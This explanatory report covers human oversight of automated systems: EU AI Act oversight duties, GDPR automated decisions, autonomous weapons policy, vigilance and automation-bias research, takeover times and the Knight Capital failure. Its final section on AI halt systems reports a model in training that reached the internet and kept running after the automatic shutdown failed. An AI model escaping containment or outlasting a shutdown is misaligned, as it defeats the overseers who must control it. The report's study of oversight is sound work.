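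Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks that comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty, but they must still assign competent overseers.

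As of December 2026, neither article applies. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

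Late standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, while the draft on human oversight was still unfinished.

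The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus did not change the stricter wording of Article 26 on the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Can a law make people aware of automation bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name any cognitive bias. They argue that the Article 14 duty does not match the causes of automation bias, because it falls on the provider, who controls the screen design and instructions, while workload, training and working conditions depend on the deployer. They think deployers plausibly have a similar duty, because Article 14 helps define the competence that Article 26 requires.

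Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by printing a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot show that. But they concede that a breach would be hard to prove. An officer who wrongly refuses one loan on the software's advice may have relied on it too much, or may have studied the file and made an ordinary mistake. Showing a bias toward the software's advice usually takes many decisions, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check the time stamps for signs of inattention, such as three hundred refusals confirmed four seconds apart.

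A court deciding whether an overseer was biased may also need to know what the right decision was. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider of hiring software counts a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. An overseer may still judge it fair, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage, and with groups this small, one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal.

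Measures against automation bias could also make overseers reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from the Act's focus on this one bias that lawmakers preferred human autonomy, even if it led to some human errors. That is a lot to infer from a single phrase. Point (c) requires overseers to be able to interpret outputs correctly, and someone who habitually distrusts accurate scores is not doing so.

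They also identify a gap in the definition of "high-risk". A provider can exempt an Annex III system after its own assessment, for example if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority has to check the provider's assessment before launch. If automation bias leads people to follow the system anyway, the duties in Article 14 still do not apply, because the system is not classified as high-risk.

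Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement by experiment, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. A cheaper test would add known mistakes to the loan officers' queue, as with the fraud analyst's. This would not require proving anyone's state of mind, but it works only for errors that everyone agrees are errors, which excludes many disputes about fairness.

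### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

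Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what an overseer can do, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how a particular decision was made. Read literally, Article 22 is easy to avoid, because a bank could pay someone to click "confirm" and then claim that the decision was not solely automated.

The Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), in which a bank refused a loan to an applicant whose credit score SCHUFA had calculated. The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank cannot explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it did not make the decision.

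Laux and Ruschemeier read the GDPR as treating a loan decision as automated if the score was decisive, even if a bank employee had real power to decide differently. A bank could therefore train its loan officers, give them full authority and install a stop button, as the AI Act requires, and its loan decisions could still count as automated. Two EU data protection bodies had suggested in a joint opinion that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that complying with the AI Act does not guarantee this.

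The judgment also fits poorly with Baum and Laux's definitions. Under them, the loan officer is in the loop because no loan is refused without the officer's confirmation, yet the law may treat the refusal as automated. The Court's test is harder to evade because it depends on how people behave as well as on their role in the process. This also makes it harder to apply, since a lender's agreeing with the score 95% of the time could mean that the lender follows it blindly or that the score is usually right.

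The rules may change again, because the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

### Can oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two kinds of controversial risk-scoring tool. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

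Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. Agencies can avoid the first by having a person rubber-stamp the software's output, and many controversial tools already leave the final decision to a person. Discretion helps only if people overrule the software in the right cases, and much of the evidence suggests that they don't. Police in London, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. The documents do not define "meaningful" oversight precisely. They suggest that overseers should understand the algorithm, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

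The second part of the criticism is that oversight rules can legitimise tools that governments should not use at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing defendants. The software predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required the score to come with a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because judges have no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries remain if it is allowed to.

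The dilemma is not as strict as it seems, because the score can affect some defendants' sentences without affecting others, just as a person on the loop can be necessary for one outcome without being necessary for the process. Green's more general point still holds, because a warning label and a judge's discretion do not make the score more accurate.

Oversight rules can also put blame on the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had separately admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose the system.

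Green therefore proposes a two-stage move to "institutional oversight". First, an agency must explain and justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency must then publish this justification and obtain democratic approval before using the algorithm. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights, the government should not use it, regardless of who oversees it.

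Some evidence in the review is more favourable to human oversight. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green also accepts that nobody yet knows how much oversight could improve with better design, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice.

The AI Act does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, and public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. The Act comes closer to Green's proposal than many of the 41 documents do, but it requires neither a public vote nor evidence that the software improves officials' decisions.

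Institutional oversight takes place before an agency adopts a tool, so it cannot correct a mistake in one family's case two years later. The people who approve the justification might also trust an impressive report too readily, much as an analyst trusts a score. Green does not want governments to abandon human review, and the two forms of oversight could work together.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

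US policy on autonomous weapons is even less specific about the overseer. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text, available in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, distinguishes these categories:

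| Category | Who selects the targets? | What can the operator do after activation? | Nearest loop role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects individual targets or specific groups of targets | This varies, and may be nothing once a missile is in flight | In the loop for selecting targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
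| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Out of the loop, if nobody can intervene |

Under the directive, operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon labeled "autonomous" may or may not have an operator who can stop an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories. A missile that finds its target after launch, like the AMRAAM, can count as semi-autonomous, provided its operators' procedures make it likely to find only the targets they selected.

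The directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "never appears in DOD policy". The US government has said at the United Nations that human judgment can consist of deciding when, where, how and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. On this view, a captain who switches on a ship's automatic guns for an hour, in waters with no civilian traffic, has exercised judgment over every shot the guns fire. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory oversight if the captain can revise the limits after seeing how the guns behave.

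A flexible standard is easiest to justify for defensive weapons. If a missile will hit a ship in a few seconds, waiting for a person to approve the response could leave too little time to stop it. But a standard that sets no minimum level of human involvement is hard to violate, because a commander can almost always describe some earlier decision as the appropriate judgment.

The directive's main safeguard is a review in which senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. CSIS calls this review "incredibly rigorous". Exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. When the department published the revised directive in 2023, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of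 any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Software that recommends targets exposes another limit of these categories. If a program proposes a hundred targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the weapons that strike them can still be semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the targets. How heavily the officer relied on the program would matter under the SCHUFA test, but it does not matter under the directive's definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

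A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The new version could change the categories.

The department is preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). An internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command would not in itself change what the directive requires of an operator.

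### No treaty yet

The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies what a person overseeing one must be able to do. States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. They have not even agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.

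The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States also opposed a treaty mandate.

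The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. Supporters of a treaty, such as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, object that armies are already using these weapons while the talks continue. The parties have not yet agreed on the instrument's content or on whether it would be legally binding.

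## Why do people miss failures they are assigned to watch for?

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to notice when a system goes wrong. During the Second World War, British airmen had a similar job, watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. Psychologists have since found several reasons for such failures. Attention fades during a long watch, and other work competes for it. People also accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and they understand a process less well when they only watch it.

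### Long watches

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's Clock Test, published in 1948, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, and volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for one or two hours without a break, and others watched for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

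In Mackworth's clock test, volunteers watched for signals for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council report. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging volunteers to try harder, also improved performance sharply, but warning them to expect more signals at a certain time did not. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes the telephone call as a useful interruption and says that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

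Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a loss of sensitivity), or they may want more evidence before they report anything (a stricter criterion). Signal detection theory separates these by counting false alarms as well as correct reports. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of signals the observer reports, *F* is the share of non-signals the observer reports, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

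Suppose a factory inspector catches 84% of faulty parts in the first half-hour and wrongly rejects 2.3% of good ones. An hour later, the figures are 69% and 0.6%. The inspector now misses almost twice as many faults, but sensitivity (*d′*) is about 3 both times, so only the criterion has changed. If the false alarm rate had been 0.6% throughout, *d′* would have fallen from about 3.5 to 3 with the same drop in detections. Many experiments produce so few false alarms that researchers cannot tell whether the rate has fallen, and they can then mistake a stricter criterion for a loss of sensitivity.

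A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a fairly large average loss of sensitivity, 0.71 on a standardised scale. Klein and Feltmate warn that such losses can be artefacts of very low false alarm rates, or of lapses in which the observer stops attending altogether, but they reject the view that sensitivity never falls. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still unexplained. In a 2026 experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, measured sensitivity fell sharply within 18 minutes, though much less among people who received regular feedback.

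The distinction matters for human oversight because an overseer with a stricter criterion may see something odd and not report it. A better screen might help an overseer see a fault, but it would not necessarily help one who hesitates to report it.

The decrement also depends on the task. In several experiments of the 1960s, observers monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined faster than usual. The evidence therefore does not support a half-hour limit on every kind of monitoring.

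### Failures too rare to expect

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. One explanation is that they start a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is right, overseers are more likely to miss a failure when a machine is more reliable, because they have learned to expect fewer failures.

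Monitoring can get worse while the system as a whole gets better. Suppose a bank's software wrongly blocks 100 payments a week, and an analyst on the loop finds 80 of them. A new version wrongly blocks only 5, but the analyst has stopped expecting mistakes and finds 2. Customers are better off because only 3 wrongly blocked payments are missed each week instead of 20, but the analyst's detection rate has halved from 80% to 40%. If the bank still uses 80% in its risk assessment, it will expect one missed mistake a week instead of three.

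### Competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people check a machine less when its performance never varies. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple computer flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored the aircraft's systems and sometimes missed a malfunction.

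*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes such an experiment with 24 adults. Every ten-minute block included sixteen malfunctions, in each of which the pointer on one of four gauges shifted. Normally the software turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shift and press a key.

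For half the participants, the software's reliability was constant, at either 14 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every block (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the experimenters turned the software off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

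When the software's reliability was constant, whether it was good or poor made no significant difference to monitoring. The experiment therefore shows that consistent automation can weaken monitoring, but not that greater reliability does. Even the better software missed one malfunction in eight, far more than most products in use would. The evidence that rare failures are harder to catch comes more from the vigilance research.

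"Complacency" is also a slightly unfair name for what happened, because the experimenters had told participants to supervise the automation but focus on the tracking and fuel tasks. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An employer who gives an overseer a second task creates these conditions.

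### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission) and to follow the machine's wrong advice (errors of commission). A systematic review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction found the effect to be robust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it persists with new AI tools, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

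*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an air traffic control simulation in which participants had software that highlighted aircraft and more advanced automation that sometimes failed. Participants were worse at detecting the advanced automation's failures when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they had relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

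Errors of commission are easier to measure. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

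Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The group offered correct recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

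Both comparisons are between wrong advice and right advice, with no group that received no advice, so part of each gap may come from missing the benefit of right advice rather than from the harm of wrong advice. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that trained physicians can still go wrong, but not that the training was useless.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by asking physicians for an answer before showing them any advice. The 46 physicians, nearly all experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose, but when the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct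 answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

When physicians thought that none of the model's cited sources supported its wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so some wrong answers may also have been more plausible for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason for caution about citations as a safeguard, because they can make some errors more convincing even though they give physicians something to check.

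Chanda and colleagues point out that people who deferred blindly would almost never have kept their own answer. Other recent studies also found only partial deference:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure left this rate unchanged but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.
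- In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They therefore also missed many diagnoses that the software had got right.
- In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI and mostly on themselves.

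These percentages are not directly comparable. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right and could do no harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But when the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they switched 35% of the time. The 35% figure is more useful to anyone relying on a person to catch a machine's mistakes.

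The nurses' results are also relevant to the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. A person can distrust a recommendation and still accept it, perhaps because checking it would take too long.

### Watching without understanding

Someone can look at a screen all day and still not know what is going on. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver supervising a lane-keeping car might see a row of traffic cones, understand that the lane ahead shifts left, and predict that the car will follow the old markings. A driver who merely sees the cones has only the first part of situation awareness.

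In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The level of control strongly affected how much awareness people lost.

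Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including fading skills, poor vigilance and changes in the feedback people receive, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who accepts a route doesn't have to compare roads or remember why some are worse, as they would if they worked out the route themselves. If this is correct, telling people to watch more carefully will not fully solve the problem.

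Slides from the National Academies describe a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that similarly found that people lose situation awareness as automation takes over more of a task, even while the automation is working well. The slides link this to complacency and automation bias, since people look less at the underlying process and follow advice without checking the data behind it.

### Bainbridge's argument

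Bainbridge argued in 1983 that such problems follow from the way engineers automate. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. These include taking over when something has gone wrong, so the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

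Automation also removes the practice that maintains this skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

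Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators often came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no such preparation.

Bainbridge concluded that a person assigned to monitor a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to assess these decisions if it was not good enough to make them.

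Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Operators who are made to write down readings can copy the numbers without taking them in. The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument about lost practice is convincing, and Endsley and Kiris's results fit what Bainbridge says about operators who don't know the state of the process. "Impossible" is too strong, though. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens, but Mackworth's volunteers still detected signals, though less accurately. Checking a result can also be much easier than producing it. A driver can see that the car is crossing a line without recalculating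 the steering. The argument applies best where the result is as hard to judge as the decision, as with a credit score whose accuracy nobody will know for years.

### Approvers and monitors

These limits affect an approver, who is in the loop, differently from a monitor, who is on the loop. Most of the experiments studied only one kind of task, so matching them to the two roles is partly inference. For the bank's payment filter, the match might look like this:

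| Limit | Analyst who approves each block | Analyst who monitors automatic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Less direct, because each case demands a response | Direct, especially if wrong blocks are rare |
| Complacency | Likely if other work competes with reading the files | Likely if other work competes with watching the list |
| Automation bias | Mainly commission: confirming a wrong block | Mainly omission: letting a wrong block stand because nothing flags it |
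| Loss of situation awareness | May know the cases in the queue but not the payments that the software let through | May not understand what the software is doing when it starts to fail |
| Loss of practice | May forget how to judge a payment without the score | May forget how to judge payments and how to run the process by hand |

An approval gate therefore gives some protection against inattention, but approving can become a habit. Klein and Feltmate describe a laboratory test in which people see a stream of digits and must press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. A recent study of the test concluded that errors were associated with being too ready to respond, and that the digits were too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance well. An analyst who confirms 99 blocks out of 100 has a similar routine, and may click "yes" on the hundredth before reading the file.

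## Can a person step in fast enough, and for how many systems at once?

An overseer who notices a failure can still be too late to prevent the harm. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when intervention can help. Within it, someone has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then needs time to stop, so the budget ends that much earlier than the harm would occur.

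### Two worked budgets

Suppose a car is driving itself at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a stationary lorry that its software cannot handle comes into view 180 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. It covers the other 105 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the driver has to start braking within that time to avoid hitting the lorry.

Now suppose a fault in a bank's refund software makes it pay the same refunds repeatedly, sending €1,000 a second to accounts from which the bank cannot recover it. The bank can absorb a loss of €600,000, which the software reaches after ten minutes. Payments already in the queue keep going out for a minute after somebody presses "stop", so the analyst on duty has nine minutes. With invented but plausible times for each step, neither person succeeds:

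| Step | Driver | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 1.5 seconds: the warning sounds after half a second, and the driver looks up a second later | 5 minutes: an alert appears after two minutes, and the analyst opens it three minutes later |
| Understanding | 1.5 seconds to see that the lorry is not moving | 3 minutes to find that the refunds are duplicates |
| Deciding | 0.5 seconds to choose braking over steering | 3 minutes to get a manager's permission |
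| Acting | 0.5 seconds to reach the brake | A few seconds to press the button |
| Time needed | 4 seconds | About 11 minutes |
| Time budget | 3.5 seconds | 9 minutes |

The driver brakes half a second late and hits the lorry at about 48 km/h. That is much better than 108 km/h, so late action can still reduce harm it cannot prevent. The analyst is two minutes late, which costs the bank €120,000 more than it can absorb.

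Besides faster reactions, a lower speed or fewer approval steps can help a person step in on time. At 90 km/h, the same driver would have about 5.1 seconds and would stop in time. At the bank, letting the analyst stop the software without a manager's permission would save three minutes. A stop button that worked instantly would save only one minute, which is not enough.

### How long drivers take

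Takeover time is how long a driver takes to resume control after a critical event or a request from the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared the mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at SAE level 2 or higher. The means varied strongly between studies, so an overall average is a poor guide to any particular car.

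Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was more urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only on a display. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had also been looking away from the road.

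These times are hard to use in a calculation because drivers tend to take longer when they have longer to respond. A driver who takes over slowly in a test with little urgency might have been able to do so faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

Drivers who had already taken over control once in an experiment were faster the next time. Tests that reuse the same drivers can therefore underestimate how long a takeover takes.

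The slowest drivers matter more than the average because they are the most likely to crash. Suppose drivers have 5 seconds to respond to a warning, and 90 out of 100 respond in 2.5 seconds while the other ten take 7.5 seconds. The average is 3 seconds, which looks safe, but one driver in ten responds too late. If everyone responded to a different warning in 4 seconds, the average would be worse but nobody would be late. The requirement in the earlier example, that 99% of drivers take the wheel within four seconds, is therefore more useful than a requirement for the average.

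Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the spread. Suppose using a phone raises the mean from 2 seconds to 3 and the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2. The average driver would take 1 second longer to take over, while a driver two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.8 seconds longer, going from 3.6 seconds to 5.4.

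Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), later pointed out in the presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used means, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The meta-analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into another car would have a good takeover time.

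### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, malfunctioned for about 45 minutes while staff tried to fix it. Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

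The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that counted them in 2005 and had not tested Power Peg again. When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading long after it had filled the customers' orders, producing about 4 million trades from 212 orders.

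The first sign of trouble had come at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had nearly an hour and a half to find the missing code before the faulty trading began. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff noticed an unusually large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

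Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the software was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because Power Peg started running on those servers too.

The staff were on the loop and could, in principle, have disconnected the software before finding the fault, but Knight had no procedure for halting it and no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Disconnecting a large broker during trading hours is a serious step, and people who do not yet understand a fault may reasonably hope to fix it in another minute. Each extra minute cost Knight about $10 million on average.

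Stopping the orders did not undo the trades. Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

### Thirty-five seconds to stop

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, now has a much faster way to stop its own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for AI models from training to public release, including a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and is built to stop their output if the system itself goes down.

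The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives targets for the earlier steps. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not.

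If each step took the full time allowed, the whole response would last an hour and 35 seconds, and an instant stop would shorten it by less than 1%. OpenAI may have shortened the earlier steps since August, and staff can act before the deadline. The rule about pausing, which Knight lacked, is probably more valuable than a fast stop because staff do not have to understand a problem before they stop it.

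Fast detection is not enough either. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). A 35-second halt could have shortened that run, but only once a person or another program had ordered it.

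Companies that build products on OpenAI's models must also distinguish noticing a problem from stopping it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that setting up an alert does not turn on automatic stopping. If OpenAI blocks a request, the developer's application must also stop sending further actions. Even after a model has stopped generating output, another computer may still be carrying out a command it issued, as with the payments in the bank's queue.

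### How many machines can one person run?

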